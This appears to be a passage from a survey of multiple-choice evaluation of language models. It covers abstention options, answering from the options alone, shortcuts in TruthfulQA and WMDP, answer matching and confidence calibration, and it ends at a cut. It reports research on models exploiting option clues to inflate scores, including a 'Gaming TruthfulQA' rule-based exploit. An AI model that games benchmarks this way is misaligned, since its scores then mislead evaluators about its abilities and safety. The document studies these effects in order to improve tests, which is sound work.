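When "none" was a listed option, Gemini 3.8 Flash recognized that the right answer was missing 90% of the time. That is far above the 2025 averages, but those came from a different test. The model did worse on harder material. With shared lists, it answered 38% of the unanswerable questions on the science test GPQA and 54% on a medical test with images.

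Eltahir and colleagues turned off thinking wherever they could, so these figures probably understate what the models can do. In the 2025 tests, the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, had the smallest drops on both English exams. Góral and colleagues also found that reasoning step by step made models much better at detecting when no option was right.

### Adding "I don't know"

A model that chooses "none of the above" is claiming that every listed answer is wrong, which is different from admitting uncertainty by choosing "I don't know". Prompts sometimes blur this distinction. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instructed models to choose a fifth option if they saw no clearly correct answer and warned them that some questions might not have one, although all 1,000 questions did.

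Any probability given to an extra option must come from the others. In the energy example, if "I don't know" gets 0.25 and the rest shrink in proportion, solar falls from 0.60 to 0.45, natural gas from 0.20 to 0.15, and coal and oil from 0.10 to 0.075 each. The log-odds between these four options don't change.

Leaving the option out could have the opposite effect. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, asked Jev about events with known probabilities. When it had to choose between "True" and "False", its probabilities were off by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.08 for its dedicated yes-or-no format. Porcedda suggests that Jev has a hidden "uncertain" share U, which it drops before rescaling the shares for true (T) and false (F):

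$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{T}{T+F} = \frac{T}{1-U}.$$

When T is 0.400, U is 0.367 and F is 0.233, the reported probability of "True" is 0.63. Porcedda inferred U by fitting a curve and never offered Jev an "uncertain" option, so ordinary overconfidence might explain the results equally well.

The effect of adding an extra option depends on the task. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added "Unknown" as an answer option for three small commercial models. On true-or-false logic puzzles, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. On four-option MMLU questions, they chose it about 2% of the time, and accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points. An irrelevant word such as "Triangular" had nearly the same effect as "Unknown", because the models used it as a placeholder for uncertainty.

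Ling and colleagues argue that the models could often have answered the questions they declined. When the researchers removed "Unknown" and repeated those questions, accuracy was about 66%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the chance-corrected figure is only 0.32, and much of the uncertainty may have been real. In logic puzzles, "Unknown" can also mean that the premises don't determine the answer, which is different from admitting ignorance.

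*Second Guess* (2026) tests how stable a model's answer is by asking the same question with and without an "I don't know" option. It treats any change of answer as a sign that the model is unsure, even if the model switches to another ordinary option.

### When "I don't know" pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses m points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model whose best answer has probability p of being right expects

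$$p - m(1-p),$$

which is above zero only if p is greater than m/(1 + m). For a model that gives solar 0.60, the best choice depends on the marking scheme:

| Right, wrong, "I don't know" | Expected score from solar | Score from "I don't know" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0.60 | 0 | Solar |
| 1, −1/3, 0 | 0.47 | 0 | Solar |
| 1, −3, 0 | −0.60 | 0 | "I don't know" |
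| 1, 0, 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 | "I don't know" |

Under ordinary accuracy, "I don't know" never scores higher than a guess. With a penalty of 1/3 point for each wrong answer, blind guessing among four options scores zero on average. Under the last two schemes, answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

Whether the "Unknown" option improved the models' scores in the experiment depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Averaged over the three models and two sets of logic puzzles, adding the option cut right answers from about 79% to 59%, but it also cut wrong ones from 21% to 6%. With one point per right answer and a 3-point penalty per error, the score per 100 questions would rise from about 17 to 42. The option would raise the score whenever the penalty exceeded about 1.35 points.

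Telling a model the marking scheme doesn't ensure that it responds sensibly. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave short-answer questions to 12 versions of small open models, with a fixed reward for abstaining. At a reward of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the reward from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed abstention (−0.8 points). Larger models may respond more to the reward. In an earlier study that Moon cites, four frontier models abstained more as the reward rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored less than they would have by always abstaining.

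### Prediction sets

*Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye et al., 2024) added both "I don't know" and "none of the above" to every question and measured uncertainty with prediction sets, which can contain several answers. The tester uses questions with known answers to find a probability threshold that, say, 90% of the correct answers reach. On a new question, the prediction set contains every option that reaches this threshold. If the new questions resemble the old ones, the set contains the correct answer about 90% of the time, and a larger set indicates more uncertainty. Moon notes that later researchers have used similar thresholds to decide when a model should abstain.

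An extra option can enlarge the set even if the relative probabilities of the original options stay the same. In the energy example, a threshold of 0.15 gives a set of two options, solar and natural gas. Suppose "I don't know" is then added and gets a probability of 0.25 on every question, while the other probabilities shrink in proportion. The threshold falls to 0.1125, so solar at 0.45 and natural gas at 0.15 stay in the set, and "I don't know" joins them. The set now has three options but is no more likely to contain the right answer.

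## Answering from the options alone

Answer options can reveal which one is correct, even without the question. Suppose someone sees only the options coal, oil, solar and natural gas. Three of the four are fossil fuels, so the question is probably about renewable or clean energy, and solar is the best guess. Researchers measure this effect by hiding the question and asking a model to pick the correct answer. When the model gets no solved examples, as in the NonsenseQA test of Nowak and colleagues, a score above chance must come from clues in the options or from the model's memory of the test.

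### Hiding the question

Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, tested 17 open models on the answer options alone, using six benchmarks in English and Chinese. Almost every model kept more than half of its MMLU accuracy without the question. Qwen2-72B scored 82.7% with the question and 48.8% without it, where chance is 25%. On HellaSwag, InternLM-2.5-7B scored 89.2% with the beginning of the scene and 74.9% without it. Scores without the question were close to chance in subjects such as algebra and logic, where the options look alike.

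Qwen2-72B may be able to answer a question without the options even when it could also have guessed the answer from the options alone. Subtracting a model's options-only score from its score on the full questions therefore doesn't show how much of its accuracy comes from the options.

Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, compared how much the question and the options influenced each decision. They measured the gap in log-probability between a model's two highest-scoring options, first with the question and then with a blank in its place. If "solar" leads "natural gas" by 1.10 nats with the question and by 0.70 with the blank, the question has added only 0.40, and the decision counts as "choice sensitive". About 20 to 40% of decisions were choice sensitive when the prompt listed the options, and 50 to 60% were under cloze scoring. The share was lower for larger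 models, most clearly under cloze scoring.

These percentages include wrong answers, so they don't measure how often the model guesses correctly. Under cloze scoring, the prompt doesn't include the list of options, and the effect comes from some phrases being more common than others. Cho and colleagues propose scoring each option by how much the question raises its log-probability. This resembles Holtzman and colleagues' correction for common phrases.

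### Memory or clues

To find the cause of the high scores, Cao and colleagues shuffled the options. This made almost no difference, so a preference for particular answer letters can't explain the scores. The researchers then kept each right answer but replaced its distractors with wrong options from other questions in the same subject. Qwen2-72B's accuracy on MMLU without the question fell from 48.8% to 35.3%, so more than half of its advantage over chance depended on the original combination of options.

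The researchers suspected contamination, the leaking of test questions into the models' training data. To test whether this could produce the effect, they trained models on benchmark questions. Options-only accuracy rose with the number of questions in the training data, with correlations above 0.92 on three benchmarks. Training Llama-2-7B on 15 MMLU subjects raised its options-only accuracy from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects, and from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 subjects left out of the training.

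Cao and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause of high options-only scores. Their experiment shows that memorizing a test can produce such scores, but it doesn't show that this happened in the 17 released models, whose training data outsiders can't inspect. The replacement test is also ambiguous, because swapping coal, oil and natural gas for unrelated wrong answers removes the pattern that made solar stand out. Even a model that had never seen the question would do worse after that change.

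There is also strong evidence that the options contain clues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer without seeing the question, then tested it on questions left out of training.

| Benchmark | Chance | Options-only accuracy | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
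| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| MMMU-Pro, questions about images | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |

Some of these questions may have been in Qwen3-4B's original training data, but Chandak and colleagues also beat chance with much smaller models. The options revealed more about the answers in MMLU-Pro than in MMLU, although MMLU-Pro was designed to be harder. The researchers suspect that wrong options written by a language model, such as those added in MMLU-Pro, are easier to tell from right answers. On an imitation of MMLU in which a language model wrote both the questions and the options, options-only accuracy was 61%.

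The clues in the options are hard to remove. Cao and colleagues deleted questions that models could answer from the options in at least two of four shuffled orders, which lowered average accuracy on HellaSwag by 22.8 points. But random guessing would meet that standard on 26% of four-option questions, so the filter also deletes sound questions. GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of HellaSwag, still contains clues. Models prompted with its options alone do worse than on the original, but the trained classifier's accuracy rose from 87% to 93%.

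### Options before, after or not at all

Options can also help a model that sees the question. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured this help for 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA Diamond and several mathematics tests. They varied when the model saw the options:

- Before reasoning: the model saw the question and the options, reasoned, and chose.
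- After reasoning: the model saw only the question, reasoned to an answer, and then chose from the options.
- Not at all: the model saw only the question and wrote a free answer.

Another version included the options but no question. A program graded the free answers by checking numbers and formulas against the key, so the comparison between free answers and multiple choice covers only questions whose answers are numbers or formulas.

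Every model with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options in view than with a free answer, and the gap was even larger for reasoning models. To allow for lucky guesses, Raman and colleagues defined exploitation as

$$E = A_{\text{options}} - \left(A_{\text{free}} + \frac{1-A_{\text{free}}}{K}\right).$$

The part in brackets is the accuracy a model would reach if it chose correctly whenever its free answer was right and otherwise guessed at random. For example, a model with 60% accuracy on free answers would reach 70% with four options. If it scores 90%, its exploitation is 20 points. Nearly every model scored higher than guessing could explain, and reasoning models generally had the largest excess. However, the measure has a ceiling that depends on free-answer accuracy. OpenAI's o3 got 77.3% of free answers right, so its exploitation on four-option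 questions couldn't exceed 17 points even with a perfect score.

Raman and colleagues also checked whether models were working out a wrong answer and then picking the nearest option, as GPT-3.5 may have done on the GSM8K problems. They looked at the questions that a model got right with options and wrong without them. The right option was the one closest to the model's answer without options about 23% of the time for reasoning models, and 86% of the time for Gemma-3-12B, which doesn't reason by default.

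Some of the advantage came from the options alone. When shown only the options, the weakest reasoning model still did better than the strongest non-reasoning one, and Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above chance. But the options helped further when the model could reason about them together with the question. The researchers tested this by subtracting each model's options-only accuracy from its ordinary score, then comparing the remainder with how far above chance it scored when it reasoned before seeing the options. All but one of the models they could test this way still had an advantage. It was largest for the Qwen3 models, which had to choose without further thinking once the options appeared.

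MMLU-Pro's harder distractors didn't stop models from answering from the options alone. After correction for chance, most models did worse this way on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, but reasoning models did better on MMLU-Pro than non-reasoning models did on MMLU. Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier did better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, which suggests that some of MMLU-Pro's clues are regularities that a model has to learn from many examples. Inserting "none of the above" lowered most models' accuracy by 2 to 15 points, but part of that drop could be because the task was harder, as in the earlier tests of that option.

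The gap of 30 to 40 points may overstate how much models gain from the options. The grading program was strict about free answers, marking some numbers wrong for having too many decimal places. Raman and colleagues also used simple text filters to remove questions that depend on their options, such as those containing "which of the following", and probably missed some. On GPQA Diamond questions that people had checked for a unique answer, Chandak and colleagues found a smaller drop, of a little over 20%, when models had to answer freely. Strict grading matters less when comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models, since the same program graded both.

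### Working backward, eliminating and spotting patterns

The conference summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, from ICML 2026, lists three ways in which a model can use the options. They require different skills:

- Working backward means testing each option against the question. To solve 3x + 7 = 22 with the options 3, 4, 5 and 6, a model can substitute each number until one fits. This requires the question, so options-only tests can't detect it, and better distractors don't prevent it.
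- Eliminating means rejecting options that the model knows to be wrong. Sometimes this works without the question, for instance when an option says that rabbits eat mice.
- Spotting patterns means using how the options were written. The right answer may be the longest, or the only one of its kind. This requires no knowledge of the subject.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, looked for such strategies in what models write while reasoning. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks, both with the question and with only the answer options. All the models beat chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark without the question, compared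 with 25 of 36 with it.

The researchers then classified 180 examples of models reasoning from the options alone on ARC. In some, the models relied on shallow cues, for example choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts, rejected false statements, noticed what the options had in common, or tried to work out the missing question. Shallow cues were more common when the answer was wrong.

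When models guessed the missing question and chose the right answer, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they chose the wrong answer. Part of this gap is probably automatic rather than a result of skilled inference. A model that picks solar for a poor reason and then invents a question to fit that answer might still invent one about renewable energy. The models' written reasoning passed several checks, including one in which GPT-5 could predict the chosen answer from it more than 90% of the time, but it may still leave out what drove the choice.

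One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which releases heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle. Guidelines for writing human exams already recommend making all the options similar in content, which would have prevented this shortcut.

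### The odd one out in TruthfulQA

Shortcuts matter more when a test is supposed to show that a model is safe. TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, was originally meant for free-form answers. Its developers wrote several versions of each right and wrong answer to help graders. The multiple-choice version reused these answers, so a question often had one right answer among several paraphrases of the same mistake.

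Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed how to exploit this in *Gaming TruthfulQA*. One question is what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and two of the four options are smoking weed and smoking marijuana. These mean the same thing, so the test-wise student would rule out both and choose between the other two.

Turner combined this rule with another, choosing the odd one out. Always choosing the odd one out would score 73% on 256 questions, compared with 22.4% for random guessing and 60% for GPT-4 at its release. Both rules together would score 79.6% in theory, though Turner notes that this may be slightly too high because of a labelling error. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 66.6% when it applied the rules without seeing the questions.

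TruthfulQA's developers replied in *New, Improved Multiple-Choice TruthfulQA* with a version that gives two options per question, a right answer and a misconception, matched in form and length where possible. Nearly all models scored higher on the new version. The developers infer that models hadn't gained much from the old version's extra options, so past results were probably valid. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because having only two options raises the score for blind guessing to 50%, so a model could lose a useful shortcut and still score higher.

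The new version also has shortcuts, as Chandak and colleagues' 83% shows. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that much simpler clues also help separate right answers from wrong ones. A basic statistical classifier did so with 68.9% accuracy using only six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its length in words, the average length of its words, and how varied its words are. The classifier had no world knowledge and had not memorized the test, so contamination can't explain its accuracy.

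Negation was the most useful clue. The project page for *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of right answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of wrong ones. This gap is partly expected in a test of misconceptions, where the right answer is often "No". But a model that had merely learned to deny things would look more truthful than it is.

Namjoo and colleagues cleaned the test by repeatedly removing the pair of answers that most strengthened the pattern and refitting the classifier. They then restored any pairs they could without making the clues useful again. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, on which a classifier using the six features was only 52.2% accurate. The ranking of fourteen open models stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.915.

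Cleaning the test made more difference for models trained on it. The researchers had a language model write 131 new questions whose wrong answers had the features of right ones, then checked the questions by hand. A Llama-3.2-3B classifier scored 26.7% on them after training on the full test and 45.0% after training on the cleaned one. The higher score is still below 50%, which suggests that other clues remained after cleaning. GoldenSwag shows that a list can pass one check for clues and fail a stronger one.

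### The longest answer in WMDP

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge in fields such as biosecurity. Researchers use it to check whether a safeguard has kept dangerous knowledge out of a model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that always picking the longest of the four options gets 46% of the biology questions right. A model that knew 28% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would get about the same score.

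With TruthfulQA, a shortcut makes a model look safer than it is. Here it makes a model look more dangerous, and it can make a working safeguard appear to have failed. *Deep Ignorance* tested such a safeguard, which filters texts about biological threats out of the training data. To reduce the effect of shortcuts, the researchers prepared two cleaned versions of the biology test:

- a multiple-choice version with 868 questions, without those that three other models had guessed from the options alone
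- a cloze version with 1,076 questions, which scores the text of each answer separately and leaves out questions that need the list, such as those with "all of the above"

The same models performed differently on the multiple-choice and cloze versions. The filtered models scored at about chance on the cloze version. An attack that altered the models' internal activity was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice version but not on the cloze version. The researchers suspect that the attack brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than hidden knowledge of biology.

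Another of their experiments supports this suspicion. They tried to strengthen the safeguard by training models on deliberately false documents about biological threats. This often raised the filtered models' scores, even though false documents shouldn't teach true facts. They think the documents may have made the models familiar enough with biology to use the clues in the options.

### Free answers matched to a reference

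Chandak and colleagues argue that testers should stop showing options. In their alternative, answer matching, the tested model gets only the question and writes its own answer. A second model gets the question, the response and the reference answer, and checks whether the response means the same thing as the reference. Humanity's Last Exam already uses this kind of grading.

The study compared grading methods using Scott's π, which measures agreement between two graders after adjusting for chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The reference grader was a rule-based program that checked Qwen2.5-7B's free-form answers to hard mathematics problems.

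| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Separate true-or-false question for each option | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

Even a very small model could match answers almost perfectly. In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the program, the model had picked the right option but had failed to produce the right answer itself. True-or-false questions and matching gave nearly the same overall accuracy (about 50% and 52%), but they often marked different questions as correct.

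People graded four leading models' free answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Recent models that checked whether each answer matched the reference answer agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Switching from multiple choice to this kind of matching also changed the ranking of 17 models, so multiple choice does more than raise scores.

These results favor matching partly because of the study design. The human graders also compared each response with the reference answer, so an error in that answer would make both them and the matching model grade incorrectly without lowering their agreement. Multiple choice scores poorly on this measure because it tests the ability to recognize an answer instead of producing one.

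Matching also produces errors. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where a judge model's own knowledge leads it to grade wrongly even when it has a reference answer. The grader also has to decide how much detail is enough, as in semantic entropy when one reply is "Paris" and another is "France". Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague answers or several answers at once. Until someone does, they suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside matching scores.

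Using a matching model cost no more overall than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they were given answer options. They often solved the problem first, then started again if their answer wasn't among them.

The larger practical problem is that many existing questions don't work without their options. A question like "Which of these best describes…" would need rewriting or a long list of acceptable answers. Removing questions that were too vague or had several possible answers cut the two benchmarks by more than half, and the remaining questions leaned toward science and mathematics.

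Raman and colleagues prefer to keep multiple choice but show the options only after the model has reasoned. They found that multiple-choice scores then remained a good guide to free-answer performance. This method needs no grading model, but the model being tested can work out the right answer and then pick the wrong letter. This error occurred at rates from 0.8% for Llama-3-8B to 67.5% for Qwen2.5-32B. The method also works less well for models that always reason before replying, since they can reconsider their answer once they see the options.

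### When using the options is fair

Balepur and colleagues argue that a model isn't always cheating when it answers correctly from the options alone. A student who rejects an option because spiders don't eat grass is using biology, which is the subject of the test. Working out a missing question from its possible answers may be harder than answering it. The researchers recommend reading the model's reasoning to distinguish these cases from reliance on shallow cues, then fixing the questions that reward those cues.

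Whether a strategy is fair also depends on what the score is meant to predict. A decision model always receives a list, so comparing and eliminating options is part of the task. But patterns in how distractors are written won't help it sort a bank's messages, because the list of categories is the same for every message. A high score that relies on those patterns would overstate how well the model sorts messages.

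Most people who use a chatbot don't supply a list of possible answers. Raman and colleagues cite a study of real conversations in which only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions. Even when a model legitimately eliminates options or works backward from them, its score can overstate how capable these users will find it. WMDP scores have the same problem, since someone seeking dangerous knowledge wouldn't normally have four answers to choose from. A cloze or free-answer test is closer to that situation, although a model that can recognize a correct procedure could still help someone who already has several possible procedures.

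## Distractors and stated confidence

Listing answer options can change a model's stated confidence as well as its answer, but it isn't obvious whether confidence will rise or fall. Three plausible distractors might lower the model's confidence in its initial answer, while a guarantee that the right answer is listed should raise its confidence in its best guess.

### The same questions with and without options

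*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested six models on 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. Each model answered every question twice, once without answer options and once by choosing among the right answer and three distractors that GPT-4o-mini had written. Each time, it also stated its confidence from 0 to 100. When asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, one model answered Geoffrey Hinton with 93% confidence, but the correct answer is Michio Sugeno.

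| Model | Accuracy, free | Accuracy, options | ECE, free | ECE, options | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 | 1,569 | 137 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20.4% | 65.4% | 0.612 | 0.165 | 1,877 | 81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 47.4% | 0.750 | 0.320 | 1,644 | 109 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 44.6% | 0.799 | 0.367 | 1,355 | 67 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 44.0% | 0.810 | 0.361 | 1,382 | 62 |
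| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5% | 45.6% | 0.799 | 0.367 | 1,143 | 68 |

"Helped" counts the questions that a model got right only with the options, and "harmed" counts those it got right only without them. Both counts seem to leave out questions that the model declined to answer when it had no options, since the difference between the two counts is smaller than the rise in accuracy.

The larger models lost a smaller share of their right answers when shown the options, so by this measure they were harder to distract. GPT-4o lost 137 of about 1,520, or 9%, and GPT-4-turbo also lost 9%, while the other four models lost 28 to 30%. Chhikara concludes that larger models are more easily distracted, partly because GPT-4o lost more right answers than the small models did, but GPT-4o had far more to lose.

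Guessing explains roughly half of the gain in accuracy. If GPT-4o had still answered 35.1% of the questions correctly and guessed among four options on the rest, it would have scored 51.4%. Llama 3 8B would have scored 28.6% in the same way. Their actual scores were 22 and 15 points higher, so the options must have helped in other ways too.

The change in confidence is much smaller. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus expected calibration error (ECE), and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. The sum for GPT-4o is 80% without options and 77% with them. Across the six models, it is 80 to 86% without options and 77 to 82% with them. These are upper limits, but they should be close to the true averages wherever overconfidence was severe. Calibration improved mainly because accuracy rose closer to confidence, which hardly changed.

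That is odd, because the second prompt guaranteed that one of the options was right. The models may have been copying confidences from the prompt. Both versions included the same six solved examples, and the three that looked easiest had confidences of 81, 87 and 91.

### From a few options to sixty

Chhikara compared questions with no answer options to questions with four. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, varied the number of options up to 60, using models of up to 12 billion parameters. They filled a sentence such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" with each candidate answer, computed the probability of each complete sentence, and converted these probabilities into shares with a softmax. They took the top answer's share as the model's confidence instead of asking the model to state it. They measured miscalibration with a version of expected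 calibration error (ECE) in which every bin holds the same number of answers.

Average confidence and accuracy both fell as the list of answer options grew, but at different rates. In models that predict the next word and have fewer than a billion parameters, confidence fell faster, so the calibration error shrank. In Qwen3.5-4B and in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, accuracy fell faster at first, so the error grew. The error levelled off after 15 to 20 options in the larger next-word models and all the blank-filling models.

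This can happen without any change in knowledge. Suppose a model's chosen answer always has nine times the strength of each of the other options, and its accuracy starts at 75% with two options and follows the option-count law with a slope of 0.8.

| Options | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 75% | 15 |
| 4 | 75% | 55% | 20 |
| 10 | 50% | 34% | 16 |
| 20 | 32% | 22% | 10 |
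| 60 | 13% | 10% | 3 |

This model would look badly overconfident in a test with four options and well calibrated in one with 60. The same problem affects comparisons between benchmarks whose lists differ in length. BEAR, the set of facts that Kissling and colleagues mainly used, has 60 options for some kinds of fact and an average of 6.5 for the rest, while FACTOR, another factual test, always has four. OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, had a calibration error of 0.154 on BEAR and 0.323 on FACTOR, but its accuracy was higher on FACTOR. Both differences may come from the number of options, so they don't show that the model has learned more of the facts in FACTOR or that its confidence is less reliable there.

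When Kissling and colleagues cut BEAR questions to five options, the results were close to those on FACTOR. GPT-2 Large scored 49.0% on BEAR with an error of 0.330, and OPT-6.7B scored 49.3% on FACTOR with an error of 0.323. This is good evidence that the number of options matters, but it doesn't isolate the size of the effect, because the shortened lists covered only the kinds of fact that originally had 60 options.

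Stated confidence needn't follow this pattern, because a longer list of options lowers the top share in a softmax but doesn't automatically lower a number that the model writes. A model that guesses at random and always states 80% confidence overstates its accuracy by 30 percentage points with two options, 55 with four and 70 with ten.

Even softmax confidence can rise while accuracy falls if software rescales it. Khan and colleagues found that the released version of Laya had an average confidence of 91% with two options, 84% with four and 95% with twelve, while its accuracy fell from 95% to 90% to 74%. The changing divisor in Laya's software caused this mismatch.

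Khan and colleagues tried to correct this with an extra divisor that depends on the option count, fitted on support messages. It cut Laya's ECE from 0.224 to 0.150 on a merged list of 24 labels, but raised it from 0.067 to 0.100 on six-option questions about requests to a personnel department. The best extra divisor for twelve options was 4.0 on the support messages and 1.6 on the personnel requests. A fair comparison therefore requires matching the option count, but matching it isn't enough to predict results on one set of questions from results on another.

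### Dividing by the rivals

Distractors can also help measure confidence in an answer that a model has already given. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, suspect that a model which knows little about a subject tends to accept whatever claim it is asked to judge, a tendency they call suggestibility. In one example, GPT-4.1 said with 100% confidence that a Mufti of Tunisia had served for two years, when the correct answer was three. Asked separately about other lengths of time, it also gave 100% confidence to one, three, four, six, seven, eight and nine years.

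The DINCO method treats such a total as a sign of overconfidence and divides the model's stated confidence by it. Suppose someone asks a model when a town's solar plant opened.

1. The model answers "1998".
2. It writes rival answers. With open models, the researchers use beam search, which collects several different high-probability answers. With closed models, they ask for completions of likely first words or simply for a list of guesses.
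3. The model judges each answer in a separate prompt that doesn't mention the others. Here 1998, 2001 and 2004 each receive 80%, although at most one can be right.
4. A small entailment model, like those that group replies for semantic entropy, gives each rival two weights between 0 and 1. The first is low if other rivals mean the same thing. The second is low if the rival doesn't contradict the original answer.
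5. The method divides the original confidence by the weighted total.

With $f_0$ for the confidence in the original answer, $f_k$ for the confidence in rival k, and $u_k$ and $d_k$ for its two weights,

$$\text{normalized confidence} = \frac{f_0}{\max\left(1,\; f_0 + \sum_k f_k\,u_k\,d_k\right)}.$$

Suppose the model's rivals include two ways of writing 2001 and one that repeats 1998:

| Answer | Confidence | Unique | Contradicts "1998" | Counts as |
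|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.80 | – | – | 0.80 |
| 2001 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| The year 2001 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 2004 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| In 1998 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 2.40, so the confidence in the answer 1998 falls from 0.80 to 0.33. Without the weights, the total would be 4.00 and the confidence would fall to 0.20, only because the model had repeated itself. If the total is below 1, the method does not change the confidence, since the model may have left out an answer it would rate as plausible.

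DINCO then averages this figure with the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer. If the model answers five more times and gives 1998 twice, three of its six answers match, so the second figure is 0.50 and the final confidence is 0.42. DINCO includes the second figure because the answer a model is most likely to write often differs from the one it rates highest when judging. For Qwen3-8B, the two matched on only 592 of 1,000 trivia questions.

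### Results and costs

The table gives ECE, followed in brackets by AUROC, which measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. To measure confidence, the researchers asked the model whether an answer was correct and took the probability of "Yes" against "No". Using a written percentage instead brought similar improvements.

| Model and test | Answer judged alone | Repeated attempts | Divided by rivals | DINCO |
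|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.240 (0.817) | 0.236 (0.785) | 0.171 (0.853) | 0.097 (0.879) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | 0.387 (0.720) | 0.233 (0.780) | 0.084 (0.806) | 0.177 (0.835) |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.547 (0.644) | 0.220 (0.750) | 0.164 (0.729) | 0.089 (0.786) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.409 (0.617) | 0.170 (0.748) | 0.105 (0.662) | 0.088 (0.762) |

Division alone lowers ECE a great deal, but on SimpleQA it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones less well than repeated attempts do. The combination does well on both measures, except for its higher ECE on the smallest model.

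With five rivals and five repeated attempts, DINCO took 32% more computation on Qwen3-8B than ten repeated attempts did. Having the model write and judge each rival in one conversation cut the extra computation to 10%. Even 100 repeated attempts left Qwen3-8B worse calibrated than DINCO did, while taking 7.6 times as much computation. The entailment model takes little computation to run, but without its weights, the ECE of the divided confidence on Qwen3-8B rose from 0.171 to 0.358.

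The case for DINCO is weaker on closed models. For Gemini, the probability of the answer's own text, which needs no extra calls, had an ECE of 0.098 and a slightly better AUROC than DINCO. When the researchers assumed no access to token probabilities, DINCO's AUROC fell to 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.697 for Gemini. Repeating the question gave about 0.75 for both models.

Dividing an answer's confidence by the total for it and its rivals can also lower confidence in a good answer. When asked what a character in a James Bond film kept in her cello case, Qwen3-8B answered "a gun" with a confidence of 1.00. It also gave 1.00 to a bomb and a stash of drugs, and 0.99 to a jar of pickles, and its normalized confidence in the gun was 0.17. The reference answer was "a machine gun". The method can also leave confidence in a wrong answer too high. If a model assigns high confidence to a misconception and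 low confidence to every rival, the total stays near 1 and normalization doesn't correct the overconfidence, much as semantic entropy fails to detect an error that a model repeats every time.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin avoid the simpler approach of asking for all the rivals and their probabilities in one reply, because a model can make the numbers add up to 100% by arithmetic, which hides the inconsistency their method needs. In their tests, asking for ten guesses at once gave GPT-4.1 a lower ECE than judging its answer alone (0.338) but gave Gemini a higher one (0.535). *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews earlier work with similarly mixed results. Asking for several guesses or a full distribution often reduced calibration error but made Qwen3-4B worse on olympiad mathematics.

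### Newer models

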